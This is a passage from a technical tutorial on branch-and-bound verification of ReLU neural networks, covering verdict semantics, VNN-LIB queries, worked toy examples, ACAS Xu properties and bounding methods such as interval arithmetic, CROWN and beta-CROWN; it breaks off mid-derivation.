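# Branch-and-bound verification of neural networks: how a verifier decides between holds, violated and unknown

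## What the verifier is asked and what its three answers mean

Neural network verification tries to prove facts about how a trained network behaves over a whole range of inputs, while ordinary testing runs the network only on inputs that someone has collected. A verifier is a program that takes the network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output, and looks for a proof that the output meets the condition at every point in the region, including the infinitely many untested ones.

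Branch and bound, an optimisation method dating from 1960, is a way of organising that search. The program computes a guaranteed bound on the output over the region. If the bound is too loose to determine the answer, the program cuts the region into smaller pieces and bounds each of those. The best-performing tools in the field's annual competition work this way, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A run ends with the answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

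### The network, the region and the property

A feed-forward network computes its output one layer at a time. Each layer takes the numbers z from the layer before it, forms the weighted sums Wz + b (training has fixed the weights W and the offsets b), and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. In most networks that people verify this way, the function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which maps a sum x to max(x, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each of these two cases is linear, so if you knew which case every ReLU was in, the whole network would be a linear function. But n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

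*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) writes the question as an implication: if an input x lies in the region C, then the output f(x) satisfies the property P. The region has to be bounded and is usually a box, which gives each input coordinate a lowest and a highest value.

The first example is an image classifier, which takes pixel values as input, outputs one score per label, and picks the label with the highest score. For a photograph that the network labels "cat", the input region is every image whose pixel values all lie within some small ε of that photograph's, and the property is that "cat" still outscores every other label. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with ε at 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps on the usual brightness scale. The input region is then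 a box with 3,072 dimensions that is very narrow in each. The property is local, so a proof for one photograph covers only the input region around that photograph.

The second example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes and explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and here the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

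Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and closing. It applies when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly head-on), the own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more. Within that region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The property sets no maximum speed, but verification requires one, and other properties in the same list use 1,200 feet per second. The property covers only the scores, and Katz and colleagues left for later work whether two aircraft that follow the advice then miss each other.

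### Turning the property into one number

Properties come in many shapes, and it is convenient to reduce them all to the sign of a single number, the margin. Suppose the property is one linear inequality on the outputs, c·y > b. Bunel and colleagues append one more layer to the network, with weights c and offset −b, so that the enlarged network computes

m = c·y − b.

This margin is positive exactly where the input satisfies the property. Where it is zero or negative, the input is a counterexample.

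If a property joins several inequalities with AND, all their margins must be positive, so the combined margin is the minimum. With OR, one positive margin is enough, so the combined margin is the maximum. For the photograph, "cat" must beat every rival label j, so the margin is the minimum over j of (y_cat − y_j). ACAS Xu property 3 uses OR because it requires at least one of the other four advisories to score below "clear of conflict" (COC), so the margin is the maximum over those four of (y_COC − y_j).

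The two can nest. Property 8 covers a case with large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left" (WL), and it requires the network to answer either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Exact ties aside, that means each of the other three advisories must lose to one of these two:

m = min over the other three j of max(y_j − y_WL, y_j − y_COC).

The problem stays within ReLU networks because maxima and minima can be written using ReLUs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the identity max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q for this purpose, and a minimum is a maximum with the signs flipped. This adds a few ReLUs, but it lets one procedure handle a property with several OR clauses, which earlier work had to break into separate queries.

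The verifier must now decide whether the smallest value of m over the region is greater than zero. A guaranteed lower bound above zero proves that it is, and a single point in the region where m is at or below zero proves that it isn't, so the verifier doesn't need to find the exact minimum.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

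y = −max(x1 + x2, 0) − max(−x1 − x2, 0),

on the square where x1 and x2 each run from −2 to 2. The two ReLUs receive opposite numbers, so at most one of them is ever positive, and together they compute an absolute value. In other words y = −|x1 + x2|. On the square the sum x1 + x2 runs from −4 to 4, so the exact minimum of y is −4, and the network reaches it at two corners only, (2, 2) and (−2, −2).

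The property is y > −5. The margin is y + 5, and its minimum is 1, so the property is true. With a threshold of −3 instead, the margin is y + 3, which is −1 at the corner (2, 2), so the property is false.

### Three answers for a run, and three for a region

For a whole run, "holds" means the verifier has proved the property for every input in the region. "Violated" means it has found a counterexample, an input in the region for which the network's actual output breaks the property. "Unknown" means it stopped without a proof or a counterexample.

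The same three answers apply to each piece that the verifier cuts from the region. A piece holds when a lower bound on the margin, guaranteed throughout that piece, is above zero. It is violated when some point tested inside it is a counterexample. Otherwise it is unknown, which is routine for a piece and usually temporary, because the verifier can cut it further. One violated piece makes the whole run "violated", however many other pieces hold. The run's answer is "holds" only when pieces that hold cover the whole original region. If the run stops with some piece still undecided and no counterexample found, its answer is "unknown".

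"Violated" and "holds" need very different evidence. To show that y > −3 is false on the toy network, it is enough to evaluate the point (2, 2), which takes one line of arithmetic that anyone can repeat. To show that y > −5 is true, a proof has to cover every point of the square. Bunel and colleagues stress that the task is to prove that no counterexample can exist, which is more than failing to find one.

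An answer of "unknown" is not evidence for or against the property. Suppose a verifier treats the toy network's two ReLUs as independent. Each can reach 4 on its own, so the verifier gets a lower bound of −8 for y. It also tests the centre of the square, where y is 0, and then stops. After identical work, it returns "unknown" for both y > −5, which is true, and y > −3, which is false. Katz and colleagues proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ran out of time on the other four. Neither the timeouts nor the 41 proofs show whether the property holds for those four.

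A "violated" answer means only that the network breaks the property as written. Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 networks. These were genuine, but the property was too strict. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

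### The same answers under other names

The names that tools print can be misleading. The competition uses a query language called VNN-LIB, whose current version Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define formally. A query asks whether some input exists that makes all of its assertions true at once, and people write the assertions so that they describe a counterexample. For the toy network and the property y > −5, the body of the query looks like this:

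```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 2.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 2.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] -5.0))
```

The last line is the negation of the property. No point of the square satisfies every line, so the correct answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means that the property holds. "Sat" means that the solver has found a counterexample, an input that satisfies every line, so the property is violated.

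Negation also swaps AND and OR. The photograph's property is an AND over rival labels, so its query is an OR, which is true if any rival scores at least as high. Property 3 is an OR, so all four inequalities in its query must be true.

| Status | Competition | Reluplex | NNV tutorial | SISL library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | unsat | UNSAT | SAFE | :holds ("satisfied") |
| violated | sat | SAT | UNSAFE | :violated ("unsatisfied") |
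| no verdict | unknown, timeout, error | TIMEOUT | UNKNOWN | :Unknown |

The last column is easy to misread. SISL, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, explains "holds" in its library's documentation as the input-output relationship being "satisfied". The competition's "sat" means the opposite, because it refers to the negation of the property. The fourth column comes from VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the NNV verifier. Its status names are clear, but it describes the output constraints in a VNN-LIB file as defining the safety property, whereas under the competition's rules they define a violation of that property.

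Timeouts and errors have their own labels to help diagnose a run. Logically, both count as "unknown", and the competition gives all three zero points. A correct verdict earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150.

Some methods compute a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. Liu and colleagues point out that a solver using such a method may return "violated" because this set extends outside the allowed outputs, even though the network's true outputs all stay inside. The solver has not found a counterexample, so a reader of its logs should count this answer as "unknown" in the sense defined above.

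### Sound, complete, and why testing cannot say "holds"

A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches a correct answer of "holds" or "violated". Real runs have limited time and memory, so even a complete verifier can stop at "unknown". A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Most of the algorithms in the SISL library are sound but not complete, so a "holds" from them is a proof, but they may not reach an answer when the property is true.

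Soundness also depends on which function the proof is about. Many solvers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, though the deployed network rounds at every step. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query's author explicitly permits this idealisation by using the word "real" in a declaration, as in the query above.

Random testing can return "violated", often quickly, but it can never return "holds", because any finite sample leaves infinitely many points of the region untested. It can easily miss a violation even in the toy network, which has only two inputs and a formula that fits on one line. The property y > −3.9 is false for this network, but its counterexamples fill only two triangles at opposite corners of the square, which together make up 1/1600 of its area. A thousand points drawn uniformly at random miss both triangles about 54% of the time. Developers had tested earlier versions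 of the aircraft system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged even that insufficient to prove that the networks had no faulty behaviour.

One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, answers "unsat" based on sampling. It spreads test points evenly over the region, runs an optimiser from the most promising ones, and reports "unsat" if the worst outputs it has found still satisfy the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On the competition's main track, SobolBox returned 204 "unsat" answers and 355 counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues list only two of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. That is a good record, but the count could miss false "unsat" answers, because the true answer to most instances is not known in advance and an "unsat" counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

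## The loop, step by step, on a small network

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a queue, a list of the regions it has not yet decided. At the start the queue contains only the whole input region C. With m for the margin, the procedure is:

```
 1  queue ← [C]
 2  while the queue is not empty:
 3      R ← take the first region from the queue
 4      L ← a guaranteed lower bound on m over R
 5      if L > 0: drop R and go back to line 2
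 6      x ← some point in R
 7      if m(x) ≤ 0: stop and return "violated" with x
 8      split R into parts that together cover R
 9      add the parts to the end of the queue
10  return "holds"
```

A practical version also stops and returns "unknown" if it reaches a limit on time or iterations while regions remain in the queue.

### Why an empty queue proves the property

The argument relies on the fact that, every time the program reaches line 2, each point of C lies either in a region that line 5 has dropped or in a region still in the queue. This is true at the start because C itself is in the queue. Each pass then removes one region R from the queue and either drops it at line 5 or puts back parts that cover it, so this remains true.

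When the queue is empty, every point x of C lies in some dropped region. That region had a lower bound L above zero, so m(x) ≥ L > 0 and x satisfies the property. This is true for every x in C, so "holds" is correct. "Violated" is correct because line 7 returns it only after the verifier has found a counterexample.

The proof relies on only two facts about the program: L is a lower bound, and the parts cover R. How tight the bound is, where the program cuts and how it orders the queue affect how long the loop runs, but they can't make a "holds" verdict wrong. Overlap between parts can't either. The two halves of a box share the edge along the cut, although Bunel and colleagues define a split as producing parts with no points in common. The only effect of this overlap is that the program covers that edge twice.

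### A run that ends in "holds"

The example network computes y = −max(x1 + x2, 0) − max(−x1 − x2, 0), where x1 and x2 each range from −2 to 2, and the property to verify is y > −5.

For line 4, use interval arithmetic, the simplest way to get a bound. On any box, adding the lowest values of x1 and x2 gives the lowest possible sum p, and adding the highest values gives the highest possible sum q. The first ReLU then outputs at most max(q, 0) and the second at most max(−p, 0), so

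y ≥ −max(q, 0) − max(−p, 0).

Here, line 6 tests the centre of the box. Line 8 cuts the longest edge in half, as in the simplest of Bunel and colleagues' own algorithms, and cuts x1 first when the edges are equal.

On the whole square, p = −4 and q = 4, so the lower bound on y is −8. This gives a lower bound of −3 on the margin y + 5, which is too low to prove the property. The output at the centre is 0, which is not a counterexample, so the program cuts the square at x1 = 0. In the left half, the sum ranges from −4 to 2, so the lower bound on y is −6. By symmetry, the right half has the same bound, which is still too low. The output at both centres is −1, so neither is a counterexample, and the program cuts each half at x2 = 0.

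| Regions | Lower bound on y | Lower bound on the margin | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | −8 | −3 | split |
| 2 halves | −6 | −1 | split |
| 4 quarters | −4 | 1 | all dropped |

The queue is now empty, so the program returns "holds". It has bounded seven regions, and the bounds on the four quarters make up the proof. It needed the other three only to find out where to cut.

Splitting improves the bound because it reduces the error from interval arithmetic, which allows both ReLUs to be large at once even though this never happens in the real network. In the lower-left quarter, the sum is never positive, so the first ReLU outputs 0 and the bound of −4 is exact. In the upper-left quarter, where x1 is negative and x2 is positive, the sum still ranges from −2 to 2. The true minimum there is −2, so the bound of −4 is loose, but it is above −5, which is enough. A tighter bounding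 method would need fewer regions.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, record such a run as a tree. The root is the whole region, each split gives a region two children, and the leaves of a finished proof are the regions that the verifier dropped. A tree with s splits therefore has 2s + 1 regions, of which s + 1 are leaves. The run here has three splits, seven regions and four leaves. Their example, with four ReLUs and a root bound of −7, has four splits, nine regions and five leaves.

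The tree can be reused after the run. Ugare and colleagues slightly changed the weights of their example network and started the new verification from the old leaves. The five leaves still covered the input region, so computing a new bound for each leaf was enough to prove the property again, with no further splits. On ACAS Xu networks, their full method, which also rearranges and prunes the tree, was on average 3.8 times as fast as starting from scratch.

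### A run that ends in "violated"

If we change the property to y > −2.75, it becomes false, because y reaches −4. The program now drops a region only if its bound on y is above −2.75, and a test point is a counterexample if its output is −2.75 or less. Everything else stays the same. The program adds new parts to the end of the queue, so it finishes all regions of one size before starting the next, which is called breadth-first order.

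| Region number | Size | Lower bound on y | Lowest output at a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 4 | −8 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 2 × 4 | −6 | −1 |
| 4–7 | 2 × 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 8–15 | 1 × 2 | −4 or −3 | −2.5 |
| 16 | 1 × 1 | −4 | −3 |

The first fifteen regions are undecided. Region 8, which is [−2, −1] × [−2, 0], comes close to a violation, with output −2.5 at its centre (−1.5, −1). Its lower half, [−2, −1] × [−2, −1], is the sixteenth region. The network outputs −3 at that region's centre, (−1.5, −1.5), so line 7 returns "violated" with that point.

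At that moment fifteen other regions are waiting in the queue, and the program has not dropped any region. The verdict depends only on the point (−1.5, −1.5). A program that tested corners instead of centres would have finished on region 1.

### Finding the minimum, or only its sign

Branch and bound began as a method for finding a minimum, and Bunel and colleagues present it that way before adapting it to yes-or-no questions. Their general algorithm keeps two global bounds on the minimum. The global upper bound is the lowest output found at any tested point, and the global lower bound is the smallest lower bound among the regions still in the queue. The loop stops when the two differ by no more than a chosen ε.

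The upper bound also lets the program discard regions. If some point has already produced −2, a region whose lower bound is −1 can't contain the minimum. Their version bounds each part as soon as the split creates it, before adding it to the queue, so the program can use the bounds to choose which region to take next.

Finding the minimum can take much more work than deciding whether a property holds. On the toy network, the global lower bound reaches −4, the exact minimum, once the program has bounded the four quarters. This bound is enough to prove y > −5. But the lowest output at any centre so far is −2. A corner square of side h has output −4 + h at its centre, so to find the minimum to within ε = 0.01, the program has to keep cutting until it has a corner square of side 1/128.

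For a yes-or-no question, Bunel and colleagues therefore work with the margin and start the global upper bound at 0. The verifier then immediately discards any region whose lower bound is above 0, and it stops if it finds a test point with a margin below 0. This procedure matches the ten-line loop above except for the order in which it bounds and splits.

The paper's prose discards regions with a lower bound greater than 0, but its pseudocode keeps a region only if its bound is less than the global upper bound. When that upper bound is 0, the pseudocode also discards regions whose bound equals 0. This can produce a wrong answer. On the toy network, the property y > −4 is false because the output at (2, 2) is exactly −4. All four quarters have a margin bound of 0, so a literal copy of the pseudocode would discard all four and report that the property holds. Line 5 avoids this by dropping a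 region only when L is strictly positive.

At line 4, the simplified version can add the condition "margin at most 0" to a relaxation of the region instead of computing a number. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. The program then checks whether the constraints have a solution. If they don't, the region contains no counterexample and the program discards it. If they do, the solution may exist only because of the relaxation, so the program tests further or splits the region.

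### Reluplex and Planet as the same loop

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced branch and bound in 1960 for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Researchers later applied it to neural network verification. The earliest proposal for verifying neural networks that Bunel and colleagues know of, by Zakrzewski in 2001, dealt with networks with one hidden layer. In 2017, according to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools could still handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

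The verifier Reluplex grew out of SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output value to differ from the ReLU of the input value. It assigns a value to every variable, then repairs violated linear constraints first and violated ReLUs afterwards.

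Bunel and colleagues work through the first steps on the toy network. Every variable starts at 0, and the solver looks for a counterexample with y ≤ −5. To satisfy the linear constraints, it sets the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 4, which makes y equal to −5. But both ReLU inputs are still 0, so both outputs are wrong. The solver repairs the second ReLU by raising its input to 4. That input must equal −x1 − x2, so the solver moves to the corner (−2, −2). The first ReLU now has an input of −4, so its output should be 0, but it is still 1.

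Such repairs can go on forever, so when Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU too many times, it splits the problem into that ReLU's two cases. On the toy network, one split is enough. If x1 + x2 is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 4. If x1 + x2 is at least 0, the second outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 4. Either way, y is at least −4, which contradicts y ≤ −5, so neither case has a solution and the property holds.

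This procedure has all the parts of the loop. The linear constraints with the ReLUs relaxed serve as the lower bound, because the verifier drops a case when they have no solution. The repairs are a search for a test point, and if they satisfy every constraint, the input is a counterexample. Line 8 splits on a ReLU's two cases instead of cutting a box, as the runs above did. Any input puts that ReLU in one case or the other, so the parts still cover the region.

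Planet, which Ehlers published in the same year, chooses a case for one ReLU at a time and checks after each choice whether the remaining constraints still have a solution. Its relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but it has no rule for choosing the next ReLU, and it reports a counterexample only after it has fixed the case of every ReLU. Both solvers also analyse failed combinations of cases to rule out other regions containing the same combination. The correctness argument still holds, because the solver drops only regions it has proved free of counterexamples.

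Planet settles the toy property without splitting. Bunel and colleagues give Planet's refined bounds on y as −3 and 5, but those can't be bounds on y, which reaches −4 and is never positive. They are the interval-arithmetic bounds on the margin y + 5. Planet's relaxation gives y ≥ −4 on the whole square, so Bunel and colleagues are still right that it proves the property without splitting.

Bunel and colleagues published the common framework in 2018 and extended it in 2020. Comparing the solvers side by side let them take the relaxation from one method, add a better splitting rule, and recompute the bounds after every split. In some cases the new combinations were almost a hundred times as fast as earlier methods.

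*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts the leading complete verifiers as instances of branch and bound. Two of these are Marabou, an SMT-based solver that runs on CPUs, and α-β-CROWN, which computes bounds on GPUs. In both, the bounding step is incomplete on its own, and splitting makes the verifier complete. Davis and colleagues added the same general method for choosing splits to both programs, which would have been hard if the two didn't share this structure in practice.

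### The loop in ModelVerification.jl

The structure is easy to see in ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox in the Julia programming language that Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024) built around the branch-and-bound scheme. It extends the SISL library, which its developers had written mainly for teaching, but the new toolbox was also meant to be fast. On the first ACAS Xu property, Wei and colleagues report an average of 3.34 seconds over 45 networks, against 8.37 for α-β-CROWN and 13.60 for Marabou. They took the other tools' times from the 2023 competition and ran their own tool on the same type of machine. The comparison covers only one property.

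A user of *ModelVerification.jl*, a toolbox from the Intelligent Control Lab, supplies a problem (network, input set and allowed output set) and methods for searching, splitting and bounding. The quickstart on the documentation's home page tests whether a network with one input maps every number from −2.5 to 2.5 into the range from 18.5 to 114.5. It uses breadth-first search, bisection for splitting and a bounding method called CROWN, and passes the problem and methods to the function `verify`.

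`verify` converts the network and the two sets into the form that the bounding method requires, and then calls `search_branches`, which contains the loop. As Intelligent Control Lab's *Flow* describes it, the function corresponds to the pseudocode like this:

| Pseudocode | ModelVerification.jl |
|---|---|
| the queue (line 1) | the "branch bank" |
| take a region (line 3) | take a batch of one or more branches |
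| compute a bound (line 4) | `prepare_method`, `propagate`, `process_bound` |
| drop it, or test a point (lines 5–7) | `check_inclusion` |
| split and return the parts (lines 8–9) | `split_branch` |
| the queue is empty (line 10) | return `:holds` |

Three functions compute the bounds. `prepare_method` sets the starting bounds, at the input for forward methods and at the output for backward methods. `propagate` carries the bounds through the layers, and `process_bound` does any further processing the method requires. If branches remain in the bank after `max_iter` iterations, the verifier returns `:unknown`.

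Intelligent Control Lab's *Branching* documents the splitting options. `Bisect` cuts a box at its centre, as in the two runs above, and `BaBSR` splits on a ReLU. According to the same page, the toolbox analyses several branches in parallel on a graphics processor when the batch size is above 1. The correctness argument still holds, because the program still has to drop or split every branch it takes out.

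Many of the toolbox's methods compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on the branch, instead of reducing the property to a margin as the pseudocode does. `check_inclusion` then compares this set with the allowed set. If the computed set lies entirely inside the allowed set, the property holds on the branch, which corresponds to L > 0 at line 5.

### Two conditions for "violated"

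The documentation gives two different conditions for returning `:violated`. In the main text of *Flow*, the computed set and the allowed set must be "completely disjoint", so that no output in the computed set is acceptable. In the function description on the same page, it is enough that the computed set is not inside the allowed set and the program has found a counterexample. Intelligent Control Lab's *Solvers* gives this second condition for most bounding methods. For problems that specify a set of forbidden outputs, it gives both: the description requires the whole computed set to be forbidden, while the list of return values requires only that the centre of the input set produce a forbidden output.

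Either condition shows that the property is violated. If the computed set and the set of acceptable outputs are disjoint, every true output on the branch is unacceptable, because the computed set contains them all. Every input in the branch is then a counterexample. Under the second condition, the program has found one input that breaks the property, and one is enough. Intelligent Control Lab's *Problem Outline* defines "violated" as the existence of a single point that violates the property.

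The disjointness argument assumes that the branch contains at least one input. A box always does, but after several ReLU splits the conditions on a branch can contradict each other, so that no input satisfies them all. A loose bounding method may not detect the contradiction and may still compute a set of outputs. If that set happened to be disjoint from the allowed one, `:violated` would be wrong. Running the network on an actual input from the branch avoids this problem.

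The second condition decides more branches. If the sets are disjoint and the branch is not empty, every point in the branch is a counterexample, so a program that tests one point per branch will find one. But a tested point can also be a counterexample when the sets overlap, as happens with the false property y > −2.75. In region 16, the computed outputs run from −4 to −2 and overlap the allowed outputs, so the disjointness condition leaves the region undecided even though its centre is a counterexample. With the same bounds, cuts and order, a program that requires disjoint sets must continue to the 44th region, [−2, −1.5] × [−2, −1.5], where the outputs run from −4 to −3.

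For some false properties, splitting alone never proves a violation. The property y > −4, for example, fails only at two corners of the square. Any box that contains one of those corners also contains inputs with acceptable outputs, so however finely the program splits the square, it never finds a box whose outputs all violate the property. Testing one of those corners directly shows the violation immediately.

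According to MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, MATLAB's `verifyNetworkRobustness` function also leaves this kind of case undecided. It returns "unproven" when the network's true outputs cross the boundary between two classes, even though the network is then certainly not robust. MathWorks directs users to a separate procedure for proving that a network is not robust.

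`ExactReach`, a bounding method in ModelVerification.jl, can return `:violated` without either disjoint sets or a test point because it computes the exact set of outputs. If any part of that set lies outside the allowed set, some input must produce it, so failing the inclusion check proves a violation. However, the method follows every linear piece of the network separately, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs in a layer.

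## Computing bounds on the output over a region

Computing a network's exact set of outputs takes too long on all but small networks, so most verifiers compute only a lower bound on the margin at line 4 of the loop. A bound closer to the true minimum lets the program drop a region sooner but usually takes longer to compute. The methods below are ordered roughly from loosest and fastest to tightest and slowest.

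### Intervals of numbers and intervals of formulas

Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a lowest and a highest possible value, one layer at a time. If the inputs x_k to a layer lie between l_k and u_k, the weighted sum Σ w_k·x_k + b is at least

Σ (over w_k > 0) w_k·l_k + Σ (over w_k < 0) w_k·u_k + b.

Swapping l_k and u_k gives the upper bound. A ReLU then turns any negative bound into 0. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

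Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because its two numbers per neuron don't capture how neurons vary together. The toy network's two ReLUs receive s and −s, where s = x1 + x2, so their inputs always add up to 0. Interval arithmetic stores each input as the range from −4 to 4, so a later layer that added them would get a range from −8 to 8. The bound of −8 on y in the earlier run has the same cause. The error also grows in a deep network, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

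ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, uses symbolic intervals instead. As Bunel and colleagues describe it, ReluVal replaces the two numbers with linear formulas in the network's inputs and carries those forward. The toy network's first ReLU then receives x1 + x2 and the second −x1 − x2, and adding the formulas gives exactly 0. This works through every weighted sum and every ReLU whose case is settled. But an unstable ReLU, whose input can be positive or negative, has an output that is not a linear function of its input. The simplest remedy is to return to plain numbers at that point, which on the toy network gives 0 to 4 for each ReLU and a bound of −8 again. To do better, the verifier needs linear inequalities that hold in both cases of the ReLU.

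### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Let z be the input of a ReLU, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let r = max(z, 0) be its output. The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with three inequalities:

r ≥ 0,

r ≥ z,

r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If the input x to a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, three linear inequalities bound its output y. The first two, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, follow from the definition of a ReLU. The third, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), keeps y on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which never passes below the ReLU's graph between l and u. Together they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains this part of the graph.

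Planet uses this relaxation. Reluplex uses the weaker r ≤ u instead of the third inequality. With l = −4 and u = 4, the Reluplex relaxation has area 24 in the plane of z and r, while the triangle has area 8. In general, the triangle's area is −l·u/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter. This is why so much of the work in verification goes into tightening l and u, the intermediate bounds on the inputs of hidden ReLUs.

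On the toy network both ReLUs have l = −4 and u = 4, so their outputs satisfy

r1 ≤ (s + 4)/2 and r2 ≤ (−s + 4)/2.

Adding the two lines cancels s and gives r1 + r2 ≤ 4. Since y = −r1 − r2, y ≥ −4 on the whole square, and this bound is exact. The margin y + 5 is therefore at least 1, which proves y > −5 without a split. Interval arithmetic needed seven regions to prove the same thing. Reluplex had to split because its bound of 4 on each of r1 and r2 still allows their sum to be 8.

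### Passing lines backwards through the network

CROWN, a method from 2018, reaches the same bound without an optimisation solver. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, set out its steps:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU's output with a line in its input. If its weight is negative, use the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l). If its weight is positive, use a lower line αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. A settled ReLU needs no relaxation, since its output is exactly z or exactly 0.
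3. Substitute the previous layer's weighted sums for the z's, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the box. For a box with centre x0 and half-width ε, the minimum of a·x + c is a·x0 + c − ε·Σ|a_i|.

For the toy network, y = −r1 − r2 has two negative weights, so step 2 uses both upper lines and step 3 gives −(s + 4)/2 − (−s + 4)/2 = −4. The inputs cancel, so there is nothing left to minimise.

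The method first needs the bounds l and u for every hidden ReLU. It computes them by treating each hidden neuron as the output and running the same steps on the layers before that neuron. These steps are all matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many regions at once.

The triangle has two lower edges, but CROWN keeps a single lower line for each ReLU, so the slope α matters. Take the property y < 1, which is true because y is never positive. Its margin is 1 − y = 1 + r1 + r2, with positive weights, and the lower lines give

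1 + α1·s − α2·s ≥ 1 − 4|α1 − α2|.

With equal slopes the bound is 1, which proves the property. With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0 it is −3, which doesn't.

The optimised form, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes between 0 and 1 by gradient ascent on the bound. Any slopes in that range give a valid bound, rounding errors aside, so the search can stop at any time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, used α-CROWN in place of linear programming inside branch and bound, and report that it can compute a bound ten to a hundred times as fast.

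### A linear program over the whole relaxation

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. To bound the margin, the verifier gives a solver the box, every layer's weighted sums and all three inequalities for every unstable ReLU. The solver returns the exact minimum of the relaxed problem.

For fixed l and u, this is the tightest bound that the triangles allow, and α-CROWN with the best slopes reaches the same value. But Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can go further, because l and u depend on the slopes in earlier layers. A gradient step can therefore shrink the triangles while it improves the final bound. The linear program has to keep l and u constant, since making them variables would make the constraints non-linear. In their plotted example, α-CROWN soon overtakes a linear program built on unoptimised intermediate bounds, but a new linear program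 built on the optimised ones is slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

Wang and colleagues compared these bounds without splitting, on 200 images per network. The table covers a network that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) and one that classifies small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network, it gives the share of images for which a single bound proved that the label can't change, and the average time per image.

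| Bound | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0%, 0.1 s | 21.5%, 0.5 s |
| CROWN, optimised slopes | 14.0%, 2.7 s | 21.5%, 5.5 s |
| Linear program, CROWN's l and u | 3.5%, 22 s | 21.5%, 941 s |
| Linear program, optimised l and u | 14.0%, 40 s | 21.5%, 977 s |

On the digits, better intermediate bounds helped far more than the solver did. On the photographs, the solver took over 900 seconds per image and proved no images beyond those CROWN had already proved in half a second. Attacks failed to find a counterexample for 76.5% of the digits and 65.0% of the photographs, far more than were proved, so a stronger method could have proved many more.

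### Carrying a ReLU split into the bound

After a ReLU split, the region is the part of a box that satisfies a condition such as z ≥ 0, where z is the input to the split ReLU. A linear program can include this condition as a constraint. CROWN can use the exact linear function for the split ReLU, but its last step still minimises over the whole box, including points that violate the condition.

In the case s ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs s and the second outputs 0, so the margin for the property y < 1 is exactly 1 + s, which is at least 1. CROWN minimises 1 + s over the full square, where s can be −4, and gets −3. This bound is too low to prove the property, even though no unstable ReLU is left to split.

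β-CROWN repairs this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that puts a price on breaking the condition. Where z ≥ 0, the term −βz is zero or negative, so adding it to a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound. Suppose the split ReLU is in the first hidden layer, so that z is a linear function of the inputs, and let g be CROWN's linear lower bound on the margin m. Then

min over x in C with z(x) ≥ 0 of m(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in C of [g(x) − β·z(x)].

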